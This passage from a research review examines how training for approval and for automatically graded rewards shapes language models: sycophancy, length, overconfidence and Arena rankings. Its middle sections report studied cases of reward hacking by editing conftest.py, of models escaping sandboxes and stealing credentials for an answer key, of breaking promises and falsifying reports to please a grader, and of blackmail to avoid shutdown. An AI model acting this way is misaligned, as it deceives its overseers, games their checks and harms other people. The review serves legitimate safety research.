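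One result from the simulation also held with real people. In an online survey, 38 participants compared pairs of product descriptions, one by the original Llama and one by the version trained with text feedback, and chose the one more likely to make them buy the product. They chose the trained version's description 520 times out of 925, or 56.2 per cent, almost the same share as in the simulation. The survey did not test whether misleading claims had helped it win. Unlike the simulated customers, real ones can also return a product or leave a bad review.

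### Practice on leaderboard conversations

For *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues ran a more direct test using data from the leaderboard LM Arena (then often called Chatbot Arena). They trained three copies of a seven-billion-parameter model from Cohere, a company that also enters models on the leaderboard. Samples from Arena contests made up 0, 30 or 70 per cent of each copy's training data. The rest came from Cohere's usual mix of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual text, and the training was otherwise identical.

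GPT-4o then compared each copy's answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. Models' results on this set correlate at 98.6 per cent with their Arena rankings.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are specific to the Arena. Accuracy did not fall steadily as the amount of Arena data increased, and the copy with the most Arena data lost only 0.6 points. The data therefore appear to have increased approval a great deal with little loss of knowledge. Singh and colleagues did not tune the training, and they regard the gain as a lower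 bound on what a company with more Arena data could achieve.

The gain may have come from practice on familiar questions, since 7.3 per cent of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word the following month. The copies may also have learned to write longer, better formatted or more flattering answers. Singh and colleagues report no measure of length, tone or sycophancy for the three copies, so the experiment cannot separate these explanations. It is good evidence that benchmark-specific training can raise a score much more than it raises general ability, but it provides little evidence about dispositions. Giving the three copies a standard sycophancy test would have been an easy way to find out more.

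The training method may also have limited any change in behaviour, because the copies learned by imitating answers and no reward model scored the answers they wrote. Training directly on votes might produce a larger or different change.

### What reward models prefer

Language models learn the judges' tastes through reward models, so biases in the reward models indicate which habits training is likely to encourage. Length was an early concern, and in 2023 Singhal and colleagues trained models with a reward that depended only on answer length. According to *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), this reward reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over training by imitation.

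Length is still a problem in newer systems. In one experiment in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), training Qwen3-8B against a reward model doubled the average length of its answers to Arena-style prompts, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens (words or pieces of words). A modified method that takes length into account when scaling the rewards kept the average at 1,178 tokens and still raised the model's score on those prompts from 77.2 to 92.8, so the extra text was not needed to win approval.

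The judges' taste may not explain the whole increase. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* used GRPO, a common training algorithm. An earlier study by Liu and colleagues, as recounted in *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), found that GRPO itself lengthens answers, especially wrong ones, even when the reward comes from an automatic correctness check.

Some recent reward models have the opposite bias, against long answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, gave five publicly available reward models pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems. One solution in each pair was wrong, and the correct one was either about 170 or about 480 words long. The oldest reward model picked the correct solution more often when it was long. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, picked it less often when it was long. Training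 a language model to score well with these newer reward models could make it terse, and perhaps somewhat less accurate.

The five reward models varied less in how they scored confidence. All of them scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it was introduced with "I'm not entirely sure". When Fein and colleagues added that hedge to correct answers, the reward models' accuracy in choosing them over wrong ones dropped by an average of 22.6 per cent. All-or-nothing benchmarks reward guessing but usually ignore tone, whereas these reward models directly reward sounding certain.

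The five reward models were also poorly calibrated. Fein and colleagues attached a label of low, medium or high confidence to the correct answer to each question and recorded which label each reward model scored highest. A well-calibrated model would score the high-confidence label highest on questions where it had ranked the correct answer first, and a lower-confidence label highest on the others. Even for the best of the five, the correlation between the label it scored highest and whether it had ranked the correct answer first was only 0.35.

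For agreement, they used only questions on which a reward model ranked the right answer first when the user gave no opinion. They then added a suggestion from the user.

| Reward model | Favours the user's wrong answer | Favours the user's right answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (the oldest) | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
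| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

An ideal reward model would score zero in the middle column and 100 per cent in the right-hand one. Skywork-Llama-8B led a prominent leaderboard for reward models at the time, yet it rewarded agreement with a mistaken user on nearly a third of the questions it could answer correctly. The differences between the models matter as much as the average. A developer who replaced AllenAI-Llama-8B with Skywork-Qwen-8B would reward false agreement less than half as often, and would still reward agreement with users who are right almost as often.

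A reward model's bias toward agreeing with users is harder to correct than its biases about length or tone. To correct a simple bias, Fein and colleagues found the direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to the bias and removed it. This reduced the biases about length and hedging without much loss of accuracy. When they tried the same method on agreement, the reward models became less likely to side with users who were right as well as those who were mistaken. Correcting one bias can also shift training pressure onto another, a problem *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) examines.

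Fein and colleagues did not train any language models against these five reward models, so they did not show that the biases carry over to language models. Shapira and colleagues provide partial evidence that they do, because sycophancy followed the reward models' preferences in their sampling experiment.

### When sycophancy enters during training

In 2023 Sharma and colleagues reported that people tend to prefer answers that match the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities. Many researchers have since attributed sycophancy to training on preferences, but other studies found it in models that had only learned to predict text. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), Yao, Parihar and colleagues argue that the two groups were measuring different behaviours.

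They tested 13 versions of models from five families, most with seven or eight billion parameters. For some families, the developers had published a version from each stage of training. A base model has only learned to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches it to imitate example replies, and preference optimization trains it on comparisons between better and worse answers.

Yao and colleagues gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B". They recorded how far the sentence moved the model's probabilities as well as whether its answer changed. Suppose a model gives its own answer probability p and the suggested answer probability q. Its lead is

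gap = ln(p / q).

The push is how much the suggestion shrinks this lead. The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

In an invented example, a base model assigns a probability of 60 per cent to the right answer and 20 per cent to a wrong one, so the gap in log-probability is ln 3, or about 1.1. After post-training, the probabilities are 98 and 1 per cent, and the gap is about 4.6. If a user's suggestion shifts the gap by 2 towards the wrong answer in both models, the base model switches and the post-trained one does not, although the suggestion affected them equally.

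Something similar happened in the real models. Post-training multiplied their leads by a factor of about two to twenty, while accuracy usually moved by only a few points. As a result, the post-trained models changed their answers less often, even though the suggestions pushed them at least as hard. The common sycophancy test that puts a hint in the question can therefore make an overconfident model look resistant to flattery. A model that changes its answers less often is also harder to correct when it is wrong.

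Every base model already deferred to claims in the question. A professor's opinion, for example, moved the base models more than the opinion of a stranger who was nearly always wrong. Yao and colleagues compared ten pairs of suggestions in each model family on four sets of questions. In 196 of 200 cases, the base model and the released model trained from it ranked the pair in the same order. Much of the effect did not involve deference, since merely writing that B was one of the options moved answers at least half as much as the professor's statement did.

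The results were different when the user objected after the model had answered, saying "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" without giving a reason or naming an alternative. The three base models that Yao and colleagues could test this way mostly kept their correct answers. Every post-trained version gave up correct answers more often than its base model, even when both had been equally certain. The released models abandoned more than half of their correct answers on the fifth of questions they had been least certain about, and between 6 and 52 per cent on the fifth they had been most certain about.

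Naming an alternative had a stronger effect. When post-trained models answered correctly and the user replied "I think the answer is B", the models switched to that wrong option on 61 to 100 per cent of questions. The same sentence placed before the question changed 12 to 52 per cent of their answers.

This habit of giving in appeared before preference optimization began, so models don't learn it only once they are scored for approval. In the Tülu 3 family, the version with only supervised fine-tuning gave in to the bare objection most often, and preference optimization reduced the problem. In the OLMo 2 family, each further stage made it worse. Both patterns are compatible with the theory that optimizing for preferences can increase or reduce sycophancy.

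Approval could still have influenced the supervised stage indirectly. Developers often use other models to write the example replies, and those models may have learned the habit from their own preference training. Yao and colleagues say their study cannot identify which part of a training recipe is responsible. Recipes clearly matter, though. On the answers it held most firmly, the released Qwen2.5 model switched to the user's alternative only about a quarter of the time, less often than its base model.

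The study is a limited guide to current assistants. It uses a single letter from each answer, so it does not cover models that reason before they reply, or open-ended conversations about a user's plans or writing. Model size is less of a concern, because checks on models with up to 72 billion parameters found similar effects on push and firmness.

### Rivalry and plain optimization

The best causal evidence in these experiments comes from two versions of Qwen3-8B trained from the same starting model. A change in how training handled the reward made one write twice as much as the other. Qwen's threefold increase in unsupported numbers is also hard to dismiss, but that experiment had no control group, so it is less certain that the audience's taste caused the increase. Both results support the claim that optimizing for approval can change habits nobody meant to change. The change need not be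 for the worse, since Llama's posts became more accurate and some reward models give long answers lower scores.

None of the experiments varied the amount of competition. El and Zou present theirs as a study of market competition, but during training both messages in a pair came from the same model. Trained models competed against their original versions only afterward, to measure the gain. A company without rivals could use the same training procedure to write better advertisements.

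An experiment on rivalry would keep the audience and the training method the same and change only the opponent. Some models could train against a fixed competitor, and others against one that retrains after every round. If the models with the improving opponent invented more numbers, competition would have increased fabrication beyond what optimization alone produces. Researchers could also vary the prize, giving each model its share of the customers in some runs and giving the winner all of them in others.

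Even this would leave out developers' decisions. El and Zou chose the reward in advance and kept whatever model it produced. A company can check its model for invented figures, add a penalty to the reward and postpone the release. It can also refuse some kinds of training. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on campaign speeches through OpenAI's public service, OpenAI rejected the job as unsafe, though it accepted their sales and social media data. Competition could make companies less willing to take such precautions, but finding out requires evidence about the companies.

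## Experiments that train models on automatically graded tasks

A program can grade many answers without human judgment, for example by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or by running tests on code. It returns 1 for a pass and 0 for everything else. Researchers call training on these scores reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Most capability benchmarks use the same all-or-nothing rule, so RLVR experiments can show whether training under this rule gives a model habits that it carries into other work. Like the experiments on approval, they do not vary the amount of competition.

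### Guessing and stated confidence

In GRPO, a model makes several attempts at each question, and the update strengthens the attempts that score above the group's average. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a hard question. One is right and scores 1, while four wrong answers and three answers of "I don't know" score 0. The average is 0.125, so the right answer is 0.875 above it and the other seven attempts are 0.125 below it. The update therefore discourages the abstentions as much as the wrong answers. If no attempt is right, all eight score 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. *TruthRL* (2025) uses a similar example to show that this kind of training treats an abstention and a made-up answer alike.

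Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured the effect on four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on about 40,000 solvable competition mathematics problems and told them to reply "I don't know" if they did not know the answer. Then they tested the models on problems that had been altered to have no answer. For example, one problem originally concerned subsets of the numbers from 1 to 2015, but the altered version mentioned only "some positive integers".

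The instruction-following version of Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 30 per cent of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8 per cent afterwards. Abstention fell for all four models on all three test sets, including one made up of factual questions such as where all aliens are located, so training on mathematics also reduced abstention on a subject it had not covered. However, the models had only a weak tendency to abstain before training, with average rates between 0 and 20 per cent.

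Shi and colleagues then replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded only "I don't know" as a reply to them. The same Qwen model abstained on 99 per cent of the unanswerable factual questions, compared with 9 per cent after ordinary training. Its accuracy on primary school mathematics was 85 per cent instead of 90. The smallest model barely changed until unanswerable problems made up 30 per cent of its training. The tests included no answerable factual questions, so a model that declined nearly every factual question would also have scored 99 per cent.

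The marks in this second experiment were still 1 or 0, which suggests that two-valued grading discourages abstention only when abstaining earns no credit. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) supports this with a different two-valued reward, which does not count expressing uncertainty as a failure. Qwen3-8B rarely abstained before this training. Afterwards it abstained on 55.2 per cent of questions in one factual test and 27.5 per cent in GPQA, a science benchmark, mostly on questions it would otherwise have got wrong.

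Similarly, *AbstentionBench* (2025) compared successive versions of the Tülu models and found that the RLVR stage made the model less likely to abstain when it should. Across models, however, the more accurate ones tended to abstain more reliably on mathematics problems with missing information but less reliably on questions about events after their training data ended.

Models' stated confidence rose in several experiments, although the argument that guessing beats abstaining gives no reason to expect this. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with right-or-wrong rewards, as a comparison for a reward that also scores confidence. They trained one copy on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and another on mathematics, then asked each copy to state its confidence in its answers.

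Their main measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by stated confidence and averages the difference between confidence and accuracy across the groups, so a perfect score is zero.

| Training | Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 39.7% | 63.0% | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| HotpotQA | Six other tasks | 53.3% | 53.9% | 0.40 | 0.46 |
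| Mathematics | Mathematics | 56.1% | 72.9% | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Mathematics | Five other tasks | 47.8% | 52.5% | 0.45 | 0.49 |

Calibration improved on the trained tasks and got worse elsewhere. After training on HotpotQA, the model's calibration error almost exactly matched its share of wrong answers, at 37 per cent on HotpotQA and 46 per cent on the other tasks. A model that always claimed complete certainty would produce the same figures. The original model's figures imply an average confidence of about 93 per cent, if it was overconfident throughout. Training therefore seems to have raised its confidence to about 100 per cent, even on HotpotQA, where calibration improved because accuracy rose by 23 points. On the other tasks, accuracy hardly changed.

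The HotpotQA-trained model retained some capacity for doubt. When Damani and colleagues told it to analyse its uncertainty before giving a confidence score, its calibration error on the other tasks fell from 0.46 to 0.39, about the same as before training.

Training can also make a model more overconfident in the subject it was trained on. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), training Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems graded right or wrong raised its average confidence on a mathematics competition from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The model was nearly as sure of its wrong answers as of its right ones, and a measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362 even though accuracy improved. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compared several scoring rules on small models. Rewarding correctness alone produced the most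 overconfident models, with one exception, which the paper attributes to badly formatted answers.

Other studies suggest the opposite. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) found that imitating examples of long reasoning damaged calibration on factual questions, and that reinforcement learning afterwards partly restored it. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length were better calibrated than ordinary ones. It attributes this to the slow thinking itself, because ordinary models also became better calibrated when prompted with examples of it.

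These results are compatible because *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* ran its experiment with Qwen's extended thinking switched off, which removed the benefit of long reasoning. Right-or-wrong rewards may raise a model's confidence, while the longer reasoning they encourage may bring that confidence closer to its accuracy. The net effect could differ between released models. The evidence on abstention is more consistent, and even *Thinking Out Loud* found that open reasoning models attempt a much larger share of questions than ordinary assistants.

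### Cheating and what comes with it

Guessing is within the rules, but a model can also earn a reward by exploiting a flaw in the grader, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a common tool for testing Python code automatically loads a settings file named conftest.py. A model that can write to that file can make the tool report failed tests as passes.

In November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that learning this kind of cheating can lead models to misbehave in other ways. They gave models knowledge of several exploits, either in the prompt or through invented documents, and trained them on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training where the exploits worked. The models that learned to cheat also misbehaved on unrelated tests, which checked for behavior such as disrupting a monitoring system or framing a colleague.

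Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute. They used public software and four models with downloadable weights, two from the Olmo 3 family and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family. In one version, the prompt described three exploits and asked the models not to use them, but all four models learned to use them in most runs. Wider misbehaviour was less common, averaging between 4.0 and 6.4 per cent across the tests in the four runs with the most serious cases.

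In another version, the models learned about the exploits from about 70,000 invented documents. Both Olmo models then learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did. The smaller Olmo framed a colleague in 65 per cent of trials in one run and 39 per cent in another that differed only in its random seed. For the larger one, the figures were 25 and 15 per cent. Results that vary this much between nearly identical runs are a poor basis for predicting what a given company's model will do.

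The replication also included control models that received the same training with the exploits disabled. The larger Olmo misbehaved clearly more often than its control. The difference was less certain for the smaller Olmo, because its control had also started to misbehave more. Two of the four models already misbehaved more after training on the documents, before any reinforcement learning, so practice at cheating does not explain all the harm. In further runs that combined the documents with the prompt, the largest GPT-OSS model learned to cheat but misbehaved less.

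A larger experiment at Anthropic had more severe results. In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus, one of the company's large models, on 80 production environments they knew were exploitable. They consider this setup a plausible stand-in for a real training run at a company that made little effort to prevent cheating.

In simulated security tests, the model broke out of the isolated environment where it was supposed to work, stole login credentials and attacked other organizations' systems to obtain an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward and to give advice on making bioweapons to satisfy a grader. Before this training, the model never launched an unauthorized attack. Comparing the two versions doesn't show whether the cheating or the extra reinforcement learning caused the difference, so the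 control group in the British replication is valuable.

The model appeared well behaved in tests that had no obvious grader or offered no reward for misconduct. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research. Its written reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or get a high score. These results suggest that it had learned to pursue reward wherever one seemed available, and had not become hostile in general.

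### Following the grader's preferences

A reward-seeking model acts on what it believes its grader will reward, even against the wishes of its user or developer. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) distinguishes this from reward hacking. A model that reward hacks may have memorized one trick, such as skipping difficult tests, without any notion of a grader. A reward-seeking model can also behave well as long as its grader rewards good behaviour, which makes the disposition hard to detect.

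*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) introduces a way to detect reward-seeking. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, change what a model believes about its grader and check whether its behaviour changes to match. They do this by training the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that present the grader's preference as a fact. Stating the preference in the prompt would work less well, because a capable model may disbelieve it, or recognize a test and do what it thinks the testers want. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never show an AI system acting on it, so the model has no example to copy.

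A single belief would be ambiguous. If a model learns that the grader likes double quotation marks in code and starts using them, it may have concluded that users like them too. Højmark and colleagues therefore put the grader in conflict with someone else. One copy of the model reads that the grader wants double quotation marks and users want single ones. A second copy reads the reverse. The measure is

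gap = R₁ − R₂,

where R₁ is how often the first copy uses double quotation marks and R₂ is how often the second copy does. If the first copy uses them in 80 per cent of its programs and the second in 30 per cent, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that sided with users would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both parties would have a gap of about zero.

For most comparisons they convert the rates to log-odds, ln(R / (1 − R)), before subtracting, because a rate near 0 or 100 per cent has little room to move. On this scale, a rise from 50 to 73 per cent counts about as much as one from 95 to 98.

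They applied the method to four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, which are versions saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run aimed at capabilities. For each of three coding style choices, they tested every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional European law. This required training 36 separate copies of each checkpoint. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints, whichever party opposed it. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the model had not just become more responsive to everyone's wishes.

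The increase was clear on short Python problems and on a task involving a promise, but smaller and less certain on longer programming exercises and on coding tasks that contained a moral dilemma. Højmark and colleagues do not know why, but the model may have recalled the documents less often in those settings.

Quotation marks are harmless, so another experiment tested honesty. In the promise task, the model must promise a supervisor never to use a certain file-editing tool, but it needs that tool to finish the job. One copy of the model learned from the documents that the grader rewards finishing no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

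| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Believing that the grader rewarded finishing multiplied the model's odds of breaking a promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and about 68 at the late one. The gap was also much larger at the late checkpoint on a second task, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying regulatory reports.

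The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it read any documents, so the 87 per cent figure does not show that the documents made an honest model dishonest. When the documents led it to believe that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise 91 per cent of the time, even though leadership supposedly wanted the task finished. A developer who saw only this behaviour could mistake it for a commitment to honesty.

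The model's written reasoning sometimes confirms this interpretation. In one late-checkpoint run, the model recalled that leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then wrote, "Would grader mark that as a pass?", concluded that an honest admission would fail the tests, and made the promise intending to break it. In another test, a user asked for a random odd number while stray text showed a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model answered 4. Højmark and colleagues chose these examples by hand, so they don't show how common the pattern is.

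None of the o3 checkpoints had received safety training, the part of post-training meant to prevent such conduct, so the figures cannot be read as rates for the o3 that customers used. They also come from a single training run. In addition, the documents about one party may be more persuasive than those about another. This could distort the size of the gap at any one checkpoint, but it cannot easily explain why the gap grows across checkpoints, since every checkpoint was given the same documents.

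Further support comes from two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on exploitable coding tasks. On one question of coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the exploits these models had learned, so learning them appears to have made the models more attentive to graders in general, though by very different amounts.

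Other companies' models also show signs of attention to graders during training. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. Awareness is weaker evidence than reward-seeking, because a model can notice a grader and still do what its user wants.

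### When a trained habit stays narrow

Training can also change behaviour on a test and almost nowhere else. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) documents such a case at Anthropic. In earlier tests that used fictional dilemmas, some AI models, including Anthropic's Claude 4 family, had blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. To try to remove this behaviour, the researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas, kept about 10,000 replies in which the model resisted the temptation, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 to imitate those replies.

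Misbehaviour on the original tests fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. It fell to about 3 per cent when the replies also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, and to about 1 per cent with nearly three times as much of this material. But training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations, so the gains on the safety test were inflated.

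Training worked better with a very different set of examples, in which a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice and the model only has to reply. It used about one twenty-eighth as much text, reduced misbehaviour on the original tests by the same amount, and gave the best overall result on the audits. The quality of the reasoning in the replies mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each reply to fit the company's statement of the values it wants Claude to hold. When Kutasov and colleagues left out that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent instead of about 1 per cent.

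Released models fit the same pattern, although they differ in many other ways. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the test-like dilemmas, and its blackmail rate fell nearly to zero. In situations very different from those dilemmas, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had received the broader kinds of training instead.

Guessing spread from mathematics to questions about aliens, while good conduct did not spread from one set of dilemmas to others, probably because guessing was rewarded in a wider range of situations. Guessing beat abstaining on every one of Shi and colleagues' 40,000 ordinary training problems. Working out what the grader checks can also help in almost any environment, which is why Højmark and colleagues expect longer training to favour it. Refusing to blackmail someone earned approval only in stories that followed one pattern, so a model could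 succeed by recognizing the pattern.

An experiment with more varied training data supports this explanation. When Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of unused software tools and more varied instructions to ordinary safety conversations, the model improved faster on the dilemmas. The user's requests stayed the same, and the tools didn't help with them. Models trained on varied capability tasks may pick up general habits in the same way, including unwanted ones.

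How the model interprets the rewarded behaviour also seems to matter. To limit the spread of cheating, MacDiarmid and colleagues used inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt presents the exploit as acceptable. The model still earns a reward for using the exploit, but using it no longer means defying its developer. According to Højmark and colleagues, this can partly prevent the wider misbehaviour, though later work found that undesirable behaviour could still spread. Golechha and colleagues suggest a related reason why their results varied. Some of their models cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning, perhaps because they had memorized a trick without learning a broader lesson.

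These explanations are plausible but not well tested. The guessing and cheating experiments used reinforcement learning, whereas Kutasov and colleagues mostly trained models to imitate replies, though they report similar effects from reinforcement learning on the same dilemmas. A better test would keep the reward and the amount of training the same and vary only the number of environments. If variety makes a habit spread, a model that learned to cheat in 80 environments should cheat more in new ones than a model that learned in one.

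Kutasov and colleagues blame Claude 4's blackmail on gaps in its safety training, not on rewards for capability tasks. The safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools. Part of their evidence is that models continued to improve during later reinforcement learning. But the later training used environments designed to reduce harm, so it is weak evidence about the effect of rewards for passing code tests. They also do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that encourage it.

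A habit can also spread widely and still appear only under certain conditions. One Anthropic model attacked computer systems to get an answer key but behaved well when no grader was visible. Ordinary safety tests may miss such a habit. Qi and colleagues say it was very hard to tell from normal behavioural evaluations that anything was wrong with their model.

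## What public rankings and released models show

Most of the training experiments use small models that few people rely on. Public rankings and tests of released products cover the models people use, but a difference between two products rarely has a single known cause.

### How Arena separates style from strength

LM Arena converts votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to rank contestants from head-to-head results. It assigns each language model a strength, β. When model A meets model B, the probability that A wins is

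P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B),

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) converts any number into a probability. Models of equal strength each win half the time, and a lead of 0.5 means winning 62 per cent of the votes. A logistic regression finds the strengths that best fit all the votes.

These strengths reflect anything voters like, including layout. In 2024 LMSYS, the research group behind the leaderboard, tried to separate style from substance. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* describes the method, style control, which adds features of the two answers to the formula:

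P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …).

Each z measures how far the two answers differ in one feature, and each γ measures how strongly that feature is associated with winning. LMSYS used length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. It divided each difference by the total for both answers, then rescaled the result so that the coefficients would be comparable. Before rescaling, a gap of 20 tokens gives a value of 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens.

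In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emoji and tone. They used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to label the tone of the chatbot's messages in each conversation, from very negative to very positive.

| Feature | Coefficient, 2024 | Coefficient, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Bold passages | 0.019 | 0.014 |
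| Emoji | – | −0.004 |
| Very positive tone | – | 0.029 |
| Positive tone | – | 0.015 |
| Neutral tone | – | −0.026 |
| Negative tone | – | −0.043 |
| Very negative tone | – | −0.003 |

Length had by far the largest coefficient in both years. Between two equally strong models, the one with one extra unit of relative length wins about 56 per cent of the votes. The figure is less than 51 per cent for one extra unit of headers or of very positive tone, and emoji make almost no difference.

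Tone looks more important in the raw results. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time and negative ones 78 per cent. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54 per cent of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. These percentages are not adjusted for length, formatting or which model wrote the answer, so they overstate the effect of tone if stronger models tend to be more cheerful.

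A cheerful tone is also different from flattery. Chen and colleagues told Gemini to ignore the user's messages, so Gemini's labels cannot distinguish an enthusiastic explanation of a user's mistake from enthusiastic praise for it. The tone coefficients are evidence that voters like warmth, but not direct evidence about sycophancy.

Style control left OpenAI's latest ChatGPT model first in the 2024 ranking but changed the order below it a good deal. Five models that had shared sixth place ended up far apart.

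| Model originally ranked 6th | Controlling for length | Controlling for formatting | Controlling for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th | 4th | 4th |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6th | 4th | 6th |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (August 2024) | 8th | 9th | 9th |
| GPT-4o mini | 8th | 11th | 11th |
| Grok-2 mini | 15th | 15th | 18th |

Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. On a subset of hard prompts, it rose from 14th to 7th, while GPT-4o mini fell from 4th to 11th. In the 2025 analysis, xAI's Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell, and Claude 3.7, which has a plainer style, rose.

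Formatting affected some ranks more than its small coefficients suggest. Controlling for formatting alone moved Claude 3 Opus up eight places, compared with two for length alone. When scores are close, a small advantage in style can move a model up several places, so developers have a reason to care about headers and lists even if formatting wins few votes.

### Why a coefficient is not a causal effect

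Both analyses are observational, as LMSYS and Chen and colleagues acknowledge, so the length coefficient does not show that padding an answer would win 56 per cent of the votes. Longer answers may be better for other reasons. LMSYS gives the example of a model that writes out its reasoning on a hard question, which makes the answer both longer and more likely to be right.

The regression partly solves this problem by estimating a separate strength for each model, so a model that is both better and wordier than its rivals does not by itself raise the length coefficient. The coefficient comes from contests in which a model's answer was longer than usual compared with a given opponent's. But that answer may have been longer because it contained more information, and the regression does not measure whether an answer was correct.

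The coefficients also depend on which other variables are in the formula. When LMSYS controlled for formatting but not length, the coefficient for lists was 0.111. It fell to 0.031 once length was included, because answers with lists also tend to be long. Adding a measure of correctness might shrink the length coefficient in the same way, or increase it if models give their longest answers to questions they cannot answer correctly.

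If voters reward padding, the ordinary ranking overrates wordy models, but if they reward thoroughness, the style-controlled ranking penalizes models for giving complete answers. An experiment could test which they reward by showing them a short and a padded version of the same answer. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomized trials.

### Whether newer models are longer and warmer

Even a perfect estimate of voters' tastes would show only what Arena rewards. To learn whether developers responded to those rewards, researchers need to compare how successive models answer the same prompts, and there is little public data of this kind. Chen and colleagues remark that recent models seem more emotionally expressive than older ones, but they give no figures.

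The 2024 rankings allow a rough, indirect test of whether developers were gaining votes through length and formatting. If they were, style control should help newer models less than older ones, or hurt them more. The table lists two companies' models by date.

| Developer | Model version | Rank before | Rank after style control |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo preview, November 2023 | 16 | 11 |
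| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo preview, January 2024 | 17 | 13 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | 11 | 9 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, May 2024 | 5 | 2 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini, July 2024 | 6 | 11 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, August 2024 | 7 | 6 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro, April 2024 | 11 | 18 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro, May 2024 | 10 | 10 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro, two August 2024 versions | 2 | 2 |

OpenAI's models fit the prediction fairly well. The oldest two gained four or five places from style control, and the newer ones gained fewer or lost places. Google's models show the opposite pattern. The April version depended most on style, and the later ones kept their places when style was controlled for. Ranks are a crude measure, because a model near the top has little room to rise and each model's place depends on the others. The table also covers less than a year, so it cannot establish a trend for the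 industry.

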